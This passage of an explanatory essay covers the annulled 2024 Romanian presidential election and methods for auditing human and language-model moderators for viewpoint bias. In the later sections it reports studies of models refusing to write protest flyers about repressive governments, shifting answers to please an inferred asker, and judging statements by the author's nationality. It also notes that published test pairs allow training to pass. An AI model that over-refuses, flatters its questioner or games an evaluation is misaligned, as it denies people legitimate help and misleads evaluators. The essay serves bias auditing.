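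Prosecutors also say that Georgescu knew of Peșchir's intentions. In February 2025 they charged Georgescu with six offenses, including false financial statements and promoting a fascist organization, but none concerned the TikTok campaign.

The PR agency Kensington Communication commissioned a campaign, paid for by the National Liberal Party (PNL), to promote the party and its presidential candidate, a rival of Georgescu. The campaign ran through FameUp, a platform where companies hire small influencers. About 130 influencers with a combined eight million followers took part. They were meant to use a hashtag meaning "balance and seriousness", but on FameUp it became "balance and verticality", and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu appeared under their posts. The agency says somebody changed the hashtag without its knowledge, and it filed a criminal complaint. FameUp denies having promoted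 any candidate.

According to the invoices, Georgescu's opponents paid for those posts. A human or AI moderator who saw paid influencers posting nearly identical messages, with comments praising Georgescu underneath, would probably have concluded that his campaign had hired them. Attributing the posts to whoever benefited would have been wrong about the payer, though it might still have been right about whoever changed the hashtag.

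Other influencers received offers from FA Agency, which presented itself as a South African company and paid 1,000 euros for sharing a video. Le Monde's reporters found that it was a front for the Polish branch of a firm that markets online casinos. On Telegram, volunteers collected videos and instructions for getting around TikTok's algorithm. They also ran some of the accounts that supported Georgescu. One organizer hinted at payment, but the same account carried a note that everyone was a volunteer.

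Evidence of Russian involvement grew stronger in September 2025, when the general prosecutor's office described how four advertising companies had built audiences through cloned news sites, AI-generated articles and more than 2,000 Facebook pages, then shifted the content toward Georgescu as the vote approached. This is much better evidence than a Russian email address, but it doesn't show that these companies paid Peșchir, the casino marketers or the seller of comments.

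Several kinds of campaigning could have reached the same voter. Suppose a woman opens a Georgescu video in mid-November. A bought account posted the top comment, and a Telegram volunteer wrote the next one from a shared script. She found the video through a streamer who had received gifts from Peșchir, and she had read a cloned news site the day before. She votes for Georgescu because her son has emigrated and she blames the parties that have governed since he was born. Proof that the top comment was fake reveals nothing about the streamer, and her vote would still be her own even if a Russian-linked company ran the website. Green European Journal quotes analysts who attribute much of Georgescu's support to inequality and a feeling of exclusion. Lasconi had also campaigned against the political class, and the network on TikTok hadn't promoted her.

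### Washington, Bucharest and Brussels in 2026

In February 2026, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published a report on European regulation of online speech. According to *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (Ernst, 2026), they relied on TikTok's internal documents and emails, and concluded that the European Union, not Russia, had interfered in Romania's election. They also accused the European Commission of pressing platforms to censor content before elections in several countries.

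The documents may well show that officials pushed platforms too hard, which would be serious for the people whose posts were removed, but that would not clear Russia. President Dan replied that Russian meddling was never confined to one platform. This is the main weakness of the committee's conclusion, because TikTok can't see Facebook pages or cloned news sites. TikTok also had an interest in reporting that it had found little, since the Commission was investigating whether it had managed the risks to the election. Ernst adds that some of the removed content falsely claimed that Romania was about to enter the war in Ukraine.

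The dispute resumed in November, when AUR published a 432-page report on the annulment. The presidency answered the next day that the report contained no new legal arguments. AUR was one of the two beneficiaries of the network that TikTok removed, which is a reason to read its report carefully but doesn't refute it. According to *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report* (Rachieru, 2026), the presidency concedes that the court's evidence "was incomplete at the time of the ruling" but maintains that later checks have confirmed it.

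On November 27 Dan said in Brussels that the election had been annulled because of undisclosed payments, undisclosed promotion and the abuse of social networks, not because of Russian influence. Europa FM's *Nicușor Dan* (2026) reports that he clarified on Facebook the same day that the legal basis was the ruling, which did not depend on whether a state was involved, and that investigating Russia's operations was a separate task. Tescan's *Cristi Danileț îl critică pe Nicușor Dan după declarațiile despre alegerile prezidențiale* (2026) reports that Cristi Danileț, a former judge, accused him of deepening the confusion.

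Dan was right about the ruling, but he was very late in distinguishing between establishing deception and attributing it. He had spent much of the previous year saying that Georgescu had "without a doubt" benefited from Russian infrastructure, while postponing the report that was supposed to explain the annulment. On December 3 he said that the report would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). If it does, it will help answer the question about Russia, but it can't supply grounds for the annulment that the judges did not use.

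The Commission opened its formal inquiry into TikTok in December 2024 and was still collecting data more than a year later. *Documente secrete despre alegerile anulate din România, trimise la Bruxelles* (Draghici, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission confirmed that Romania had sent it confidential documents, the first time a member state had done so over an election, and that it expected to reach conclusions by the end of the year. Any conclusions will concern the platforms' duties under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission has no power to rule on whether the election should have been annulled.

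### Removing accounts and voiding votes

TikTok could remove the 27,217 accounts without knowing who had paid for them or whether anybody had believed their comments.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) treats annulment as a last resort for very exceptional circumstances. The Commission's electoral code lets courts annul an election where irregularities "may have affected the outcome". This doesn't require proof that they did, although some critics of the Romanian ruling have presented the standard that way. A court must still explain how the outcome might have been different.

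Courts can sometimes judge whether mishandled ballots could have changed a result by comparing their number with the winning margin. When Austria's constitutional court annulled the 2016 presidential runoff, it had no evidence of intentional fraud, but officials had mishandled about 78,000 postal votes and the margin was about 31,000. There is no similar count of the votes changed by a video. The Venice Commission found it hard to see how the content of candidates' campaign messages could justify annulment, since freedom of expression generally protects them. Undeclared money and covert advertising are stronger grounds.

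A court therefore has to be confident at several steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judges were 95 percent sure that the campaign broke the law, 60 percent sure that, if so, it could have changed who reached the runoff, and 70 percent sure that, if it could have, no milder remedy was enough. The chance that annulment was justified would be 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40 percent. Strong evidence of fake accounts can't make up for weak evidence at the later steps.

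Weighing the harm of each possible mistake, as in the rule for removing accounts, doesn't by itself justify a high bar for annulling an election, because voiding a fair vote and letting an unfair one choose a head of state are both terrible mistakes. The bar is higher because a court has options other than annulment.

The annulment can be defended on several grounds. The judges had four days between the declassification and the runoff, and reversing the result after an inauguration would have been far harder. The candidate's declaration of zero spending was hard to believe, and the charges against Peșchir later supported the judges' doubts. They didn't need to prove a Russian role, and sensibly didn't claim to. Voters also got another election within six months.

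The judges could also have made a decent argument about the outcome, but they didn't. Lasconi beat the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, to second place by fewer than 3,000 votes, so even a small distortion could have decided who faced Georgescu in the runoff. It would have taken a much larger one to put Georgescu himself there. He finished almost four points ahead of Ciolacu, so illegal promotion would have had to win him about one in six of his votes, or somewhat fewer if it took them from Ciolacu. The presidency points out that he rose from 3 percent in a poll to 23 percent of the vote in two weeks. Either something happened late in the campaign or the polls were bad, but the rise doesn't show whether he gained support through bought comments or a message that people liked.

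Based on what the judges published, the case against the ruling is stronger. They annulled the election four days after confirming the first-round result, relied on unverified intelligence notes, and gave Georgescu no chance to respond. They also didn't explain why a narrower measure would fail. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called the decision "extreme and deeply concerning". Stefan Hofmann, who heads the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's office in Romania, suggests that the authorities could have disqualified Georgescu and held the second round. That would have preserved most voters' ballots, but it would have removed the leading candidate days before the vote on the same weak evidence. Postponing the runoff for a few weeks seems better, since investigators could have checked the notes while the first-round votes still stood. It is uncertain whether Romanian law allowed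 a delay, but judges who interpreted their powers broadly enough to cancel the whole election might have interpreted them to allow one.

Later confirmation doesn't fix this. If a platform suspended an activist on a hunch, the suspension would be careless even if proof emerged a year later, and a platform that regularly acted on hunches would often find no proof.

The ruling may also have helped the people it was meant to stop. A poll by the Romanian institute IRES soon afterward found that 62 percent of respondents thought it was a bad decision. In January 2026 another poll found Georgescu the most trusted politician in the country, at 36 percent. Austerity and years of distrust explain some of his popularity, but the annulment also gave him a grievance shared by many of his voters, who are real people whose votes the court threw out.

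## Auditing a moderator for viewpoint bias

Viewpoint bias means treating accounts that behave alike differently because of the opinions they express. Many of Călin Georgescu's voters think the Romanian authorities punished them for their opinions, and many American conservatives think social media companies do the same. The number of accounts a platform has suspended on each side can't settle whether it is biased, although people who allege bias usually cite those numbers.

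### Suspensions after the 2020 election

In October 2024, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues published a study in Nature of political hashtags and Twitter suspensions. They randomly chose 9,000 users from 100,000 who had shared hashtags about the 2020 US election. Half of the 9,000 had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. The researchers recorded what each user posted in the month before the election, then checked nine months later which accounts Twitter had suspended. It had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

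*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes how the team compared this gap with the quality of the news each group had shared. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because critics had accused fact-checkers of leaning left, politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites too. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias* adds that the difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites.

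A neutral rule against low-quality news would therefore have led Twitter to suspend more Trump supporters, so the 4.4 ratio alone doesn't prove bias. But the comparison doesn't show why Twitter suspended any particular account, so it can't establish that Twitter's rule was neutral. Some accounts may have broken rules on spam or threats. According to The Hill, the Trump accounts were also more likely to be bots, though such estimates can mistake activists for bots. Mosleh acknowledges that the analysis does not rule out bias.

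A neutral moderator and a biased one can suspend the same number of accounts on each side. Suppose each side has 1,000 accounts, and 200 on one side and 50 on the other break a rule. The neutral moderator suspends 90 percent of the rule-breakers on each side and no one else, which is 180 and 45 accounts. The biased moderator also suspends 180 and 45, but 60 of its 180 did nothing wrong. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs each side's false-positive rate, the share of innocent accounts that were suspended. The biased moderator's rate is 7.5 percent on the first side (60 of 800) and zero on the other.

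*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tests four commercial moderation tools with two other measures. Demographic parity compares how often a moderator flags each group, so the raw Twitter gap violates it. Conditional statistical parity compares only people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as the quality of the news they share. The paper also tests a baseline that labels comments at random, which does well on both measures but is useless as a moderator. Equal suspension rates are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

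The choice of rule also affects the gap. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) found toxic content in 18.9 percent of left-leaning election posts and 21.4 percent of right-leaning ones. A neutral rule against toxicity would therefore affect right-leaning posts about 13 percent more often, a far smaller gap than a rule against low-quality links would produce. A platform can pick whichever rule is harder on the side it dislikes and then enforce it evenly, and an audit of enforcement alone would miss the bias in that choice.

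### Changing only the opinion

The most direct test gives the moderator two accounts that behave identically but express opposite opinions. The auditor writes a history for a sanctions critic, including when she opened the account, when she posts and how often she links to a petition. The auditor then copies the history, replaces the critic's posts and petition with a sanctions supporter's, and runs both accounts through the moderator. After testing hundreds of pairs, the auditor counts how often the moderator flagged only the critic and how often it flagged only the supporter. If opinion doesn't affect what the moderator flags, the two counts should be about equal.

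The auditor should run this test on a copy of the system, since testing on the live platform would require a network of fake accounts. But a copy leaves out the other users. If sanctions supporters report critics much more often than critics report supporters, the live platform may suspend more critics even though the copy treats every pair alike.

An auditor can make the histories more realistic by starting with genuine accounts. A person or a language model rewrites a critic's posts to support sanctions, keeping the length, tone, links and posting times. The detector then scores both versions. The auditor repeats the test with supporters' posts rewritten to oppose sanctions.

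Rewriting a comment can change its score even when the opinion stays the same. When Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 paraphrase political comments from Reddit without switching sides, OpenAI's moderation tool rated as unsafe only 35 percent of the comments it had rated unsafe before. Yet only 16 of the 100 paraphrases that the researchers checked had become harmless. An auditor who rewrites a comment to express the opposite opinion should therefore compare that version with a paraphrase that keeps the original opinion.

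A rewrite can also keep too much of the original post's style. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), edited pairs sometimes keep rhetorical cues that trigger a hate speech classifier. If a critic of sanctions writes defiantly and the rewrite supports sanctions in the same style, the detector may flag both versions. The audit will then record equal treatment, even though real sanctions supporters rarely need to sound defiant.

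The same study shows why the share of pairs judged correctly is a poor summary. On one collection of edited reviews, a DeepSeek model was right about 95.5 percent of the originals and 92.0 percent of the edited versions. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would judge both correctly in 87.9 percent of pairs, and it did so in 87.7 percent. The pair score added almost nothing to the two separate accuracy rates, so an auditor should report the error rate for each side and which side got the worse verdict when the two differed.

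### Hiding the opinion from the reviewer

Reviewers can also judge an account without seeing what it says. An assistant replaces each post with its time and type and each link with a category such as "news site", but leaves the login and device records. One group of reviewers uses this version to decide whether the account is fake, and another group sees everything. If the second group judges more critics to be fake than the first does, but no more supporters, the opinions probably influenced its decisions.

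Information about who wrote a statement can considerably change how a language model judges it. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, such as with no author named or with the author described as "a person from China", for a total of 192,000 ratings. When no author was named, average agreement between models was above 90 percent for every combination of models.

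Attributing a statement to a Chinese author lowered all four models' agreement with it. The effect was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose agreement fell by 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". Its output justified the 0 percent score on the grounds that a Chinese person would be expected to support the government's position.

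Germani and Spitale call this an anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) suggests that the models expect a person's identity and opinions to match, which fits the Taiwan example better. The models in these studies were not asked whether an account was fake, but a moderator with the same expectation would treat an exile who criticizes her own government as suspicious because she is an exile.

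Blind review has two weaknesses. Reviewers can sometimes infer opinions from behavior, since a burst of posts every June 4 suggests what a Chinese account is posting about. They also lack the context that can show a burst to be innocent, so they would have had no reason to spare the Indian farmers' Page. A platform could ask reviewers to judge the behavior first, then show them the posts and let them use those only to clear the account. Auditors would then need to check whether reviewers cleared accounts on both sides equally often.

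### Checking the verdicts by hand

To check the detector by hand, the platform draws random samples of flagged and unflagged accounts from each side and mixes them. Investigators with access to technical records then judge each account without knowing whether the detector flagged it. Appeals can't replace this check, because many people whose accounts are removed by mistake never appeal.

Suppose 500,000 accounts support sanctions and 500,000 oppose them, and the detector flags 5,000 supporters and 10,000 critics. Investigators check 400 flagged accounts from each side and find 380 genuine accounts in each sample. The platform has flagged about 4,750 genuine supporters, or 0.95 percent of all supporters, and about 9,500 genuine critics, or 1.9 percent of all critics.

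In this example, 5 percent of the flags on each side are correct, yet a genuine critic is twice as likely to be flagged. This can happen if operations prefer to imitate critics and the critics' side therefore contains twice as many fakes. An auditor who compared only precision would miss this difference.

Precision can also differ between sides even when both face the same standard. Suppose a platform removes every account that is at least 90 percent likely to be fake. If one side's fakes are mostly crude bots and the other's are careful personas, the platform might be right about 99 percent of the accounts it removes from the first side and 92 percent from the second.

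Precision is still informative, especially if bias is the suspected reason for a gap in flagging. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 proposed Community Notes, which are user-written corrections to posts on X. X marks a note as helpful only if raters who usually disagree both approve of it. Sixty percent of the proposed notes were on Republicans' posts, and 10.41 percent of those earned the helpful rating, compared with 6.78 percent of notes on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans' posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democrats' posts. If users had flagged Republicans on weaker grounds, the notes on Republicans' posts should have failed more often.

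Renault and colleagues also found that Democrats posted more than Republicans in a random sample, so the gap was not due to a surplus of Republican posts. But they counted posts, not views, and a widely seen post has more chances to attract a note. The result is good evidence about misleading posts by Americans on X, but it doesn't measure who runs fake accounts.

Breaking precision down by group can reveal mistakes that an average hides. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity detector, flagged 595 AI-generated texts about gay people as hateful, of which 87, or 15 percent, were. One of the texts it wrongly flagged was written in the voice of someone glad to be gay. The detector had apparently learned to react to a word, much as a classifier meant to find fake accounts can learn to recognize a topic instead.

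An auditor learns very little from hand checks about fakes the detector missed. In the million-person debate with 200 fakes, a detector with 95 percent recall would miss 10, and a random sample of 10,000 unflagged accounts would probably contain none of them. Sampling heavily just below the detector's cutoff helps, as does adding accounts from operations the platform has already confirmed.

Investigators also disagree with one another. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of disputed decisions by Reddit's volunteer moderators, found that language models matched the moderators more consistently on removals than on approvals. If a platform used a model for the hand check, the model would therefore be less reliable on approvals, the verdict a wrongly flagged dissident needs.

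### When the moderator is a language model

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether a political persona changes how a model moderates. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire in the roles of 200,000 invented people, then chose 400 of the most extreme personas for each model. In those roles, the models classified posts and memes as hateful or not.

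Personas hardly changed overall accuracy. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model, was 78.0 percent accurate without a persona and 78.3 percent accurate with one. But on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had labeled hateful, the model's judgments depended on its persona and on which group the post attacked.

| Group attacked | Posts flagged with a left-wing persona | Posts flagged with a right-wing persona |
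|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

A smaller Llama model behaved differently, flagging more posts about every group when given left-wing personas. No sensible platform would tell its moderator to be an extreme partisan, and these models are well behind current ones. Still, a standard accuracy test would have missed the bias completely.

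A model's apparent politics also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political surveys. On 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised the original share only to 85 to 93 percent, partly because it was already high.

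An auditor may therefore learn little about how a model behaves at work from one neutral-looking prompt. The auditor needs the platform's actual instructions, and should test whether the verdict changes when the prompt mentions a government client or quotes the account's biography. The auditor also needs the same system the platform uses. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and Gemini consistently moderated sensitive statements more strictly on their websites than through their programming interfaces.

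Results for one moderation system may not apply to another. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes compared seven systems. According to PsyPost, they included neutral and positive sentences to measure false positives. Lelkes told the Annenberg School for Communication that companies decide what speech is allowed "without any consistent standard".

### Paired prompts at OpenAI and Anthropic

The large AI companies run their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with each topic's questions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in five steps. A GPT-5 model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for faults such as expressing personal opinions, covering one side more fully or refusing without good reason. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower (less biased) than GPT-4o and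 o3, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138. Strongly worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. That share depends heavily on how many answers concern politics. If one answer in a hundred did, nearly 1 percent of the political answers could be biased and the overall share would still be below 0.01 percent.

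Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

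People may reasonably distrust the results when a company uses a model to grade itself. Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades with GPT-5, and the two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, whereas human graders agreed in only 85 percent of cases in a similar test. High agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, since they could share a slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that never did what the user asked. People from both parties could provide an outside check. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

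These scores do not transfer directly to moderation. Both companies tested how a model answers a user, and a model that writes equally good essays for both sides might still rate one side's accounts as more suspicious. Anthropic also tested Claude with the instructions it uses on its own website, which it described before the 2026 midterms as reinforcing political neutrality. A platform that builds a moderator on Claude writes its own instructions. It would need to repeat the paired test with account histories in place of essay requests.

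A measured rate of bias depends as much on how bias is defined as on the model. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) tested how six leading models associated political parties with good and bad qualities, and found partisan bias in more than 91 percent of each model's responses. The gap between that figure and OpenAI's 0.01 percent comes largely from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as bias.

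### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine sanctions supporters and 2 percent of genuine critics. An auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference (the test's power), while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none, needs this many genuine accounts on each side:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

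Here p₁ and p₂ are the two false-positive rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The result is 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 accounts on each side. Smaller differences and lower rates require far more accounts.

| False-positive rates to tell apart | Genuine accounts needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
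| 1% and 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.002% and 0.004% | about 1.2 million |

Testing in pairs takes fewer accounts because the two versions of each account differ only in opinion. Suppose the detector flags both versions in 0.8 percent of pairs, only the critic in 1.2 percent and only the supporter in 0.2 percent. The overall rates are still 2 percent for critics and 1 percent for supporters, but about 1,100 pairs (2,200 accounts) would be enough to detect the difference, instead of 4,600 accounts.

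The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a detector that flags one member of a peace campaign will probably flag the others. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of accounts from each campaign and ρ measures how similar the verdicts within a campaign are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 50 accounts per campaign and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, so the auditor needs about 13,700 accounts on each side from some 270 campaigns. Adding another thousand members of the same few campaigns would help very little.

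Showing that a detector is accurate enough for the million-person debate is harder still. For 90 percent precision, its false-positive rate had to be near 0.002 percent. If r is the highest acceptable rate, the number of genuine accounts that must pass without an error, for 95 percent confidence, is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

If r is 0.0021 percent, the audit needs about 142,000 accounts, or about 225,000 if there is a single false alarm. If each check took ten minutes, confirming that all 142,000 accounts were genuine would take one person about 12 years of full-time work.

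A platform can avoid most of this work by checking every account the detector flags. A detector that accurate would flag only about 211 of the million accounts, of which 21 would be genuine. Investigators could review all 211 in a week or two and measure the false-positive rate for that debate.

They still might not learn whether the errors favored a side. If the two sides were equally large, 21 errors could easily split 14 to 7 by chance. The split would have to reach 16 to 5 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and even that would be weak evidence if most of the 16 errors involved the same campaign. The platform would need to combine results from many debates.

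An audit that is too small can also make a biased detector look fair. With 500 genuine accounts on each side, 10 errors among the critics and 5 on the other side would not be a statistically significant difference. The true difference could be from half a point in the critics' favor to 2.5 points against them, so the auditor should publish that range instead of reporting "no significant bias".

### Opinions outside left and right

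OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the main US parties, and Anthropic also focused on American politics. Many of the people most at risk from a moderator don't fit that division. Suppose 5 percent of left-wing users and 5 percent of right-wing users oppose the sanctions. If the detector wrongly flags 10 percent of these critics and 1 percent of everybody else, its false-positive rate is 1.45 percent on both the left and the right. A left-right audit would find no difference, so the auditor has to compare users by their views on the sanctions.

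Models can also treat criticism of some governments differently from criticism of others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models by asking them to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 14 percent of requests about places such as Chile and Taiwan, where people can criticize the government freely, and 34 percent of requests about China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, which punish critics. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the king of Thailand because of Thai laws on insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

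The Board could not determine the cause, and refusing to write a flyer is different from removing one. But a moderator built on these models might also be stricter with a Thai dissident than with a Chilean one. An auditor could test this by giving the moderator protest campaigns that differ only in the government they target.

The Board's researchers worked only in English, as did Achara and Chhabra, who cite earlier work showing that Perspective moderated German more heavily than other languages. German has far more training data than Balochi. In a small language, there may also be too few accounts to detect bias. If only 1,000 genuine accounts discuss a subject, 500 on each side, and the false-positive rate is 1 percent for one side, it would have to be roughly 3.7 percent for the other before the auditor had an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference. The best options are to check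 every flagged account by hand, combine several months of data and write pairs with speakers of the language.

### Who writes the test and who gets the data

Whoever chooses the pairs of opposing posts for an audit decides which opinions count as opposites. The opposite of "End the sanctions now" might be "Keep the sanctions" or "Bomb them", and a detector will probably treat those very differently. A platform could let members of each camp write their own side's posts and object to the other's, and an outside body could settle disputes. The people who judge the posts also need to be politically balanced. R Street Institute's *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* cites a 2023 survey in which 90 percent of misinformation experts leaned left. That doesn't make their judgments wrong, but Mosleh and his colleagues were wise to recruit balanced panels as well.

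Anthropic published its test so that others could repeat and criticize it. Publishing every test pair also lets a developer train a model to pass, so an auditor should keep some pairs secret and replace them regularly.

Outsiders can do only some of these audits. Renault and colleagues could study Community Notes because X publishes the full data, though they needed access to X's paid interface to measure who posts. Meta has widened researchers' access to its content library, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. But researchers can't learn from a collection of posts which accounts a detector flagged, what scores they received or which logins they shared. In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study certain risks. They could ask for random samples of flagged accounts, with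 the reasons each was flagged.

Without such data, outsiders can copy the design of the Twitter study. They can randomly sample accounts on both sides of an argument before a vote, record how the accounts behave, and check later which are gone. This worked in 2020 because the researchers had stored the posts before Twitter suspended anyone. The method can't detect when a platform reduces an account's reach, because the account stays up.
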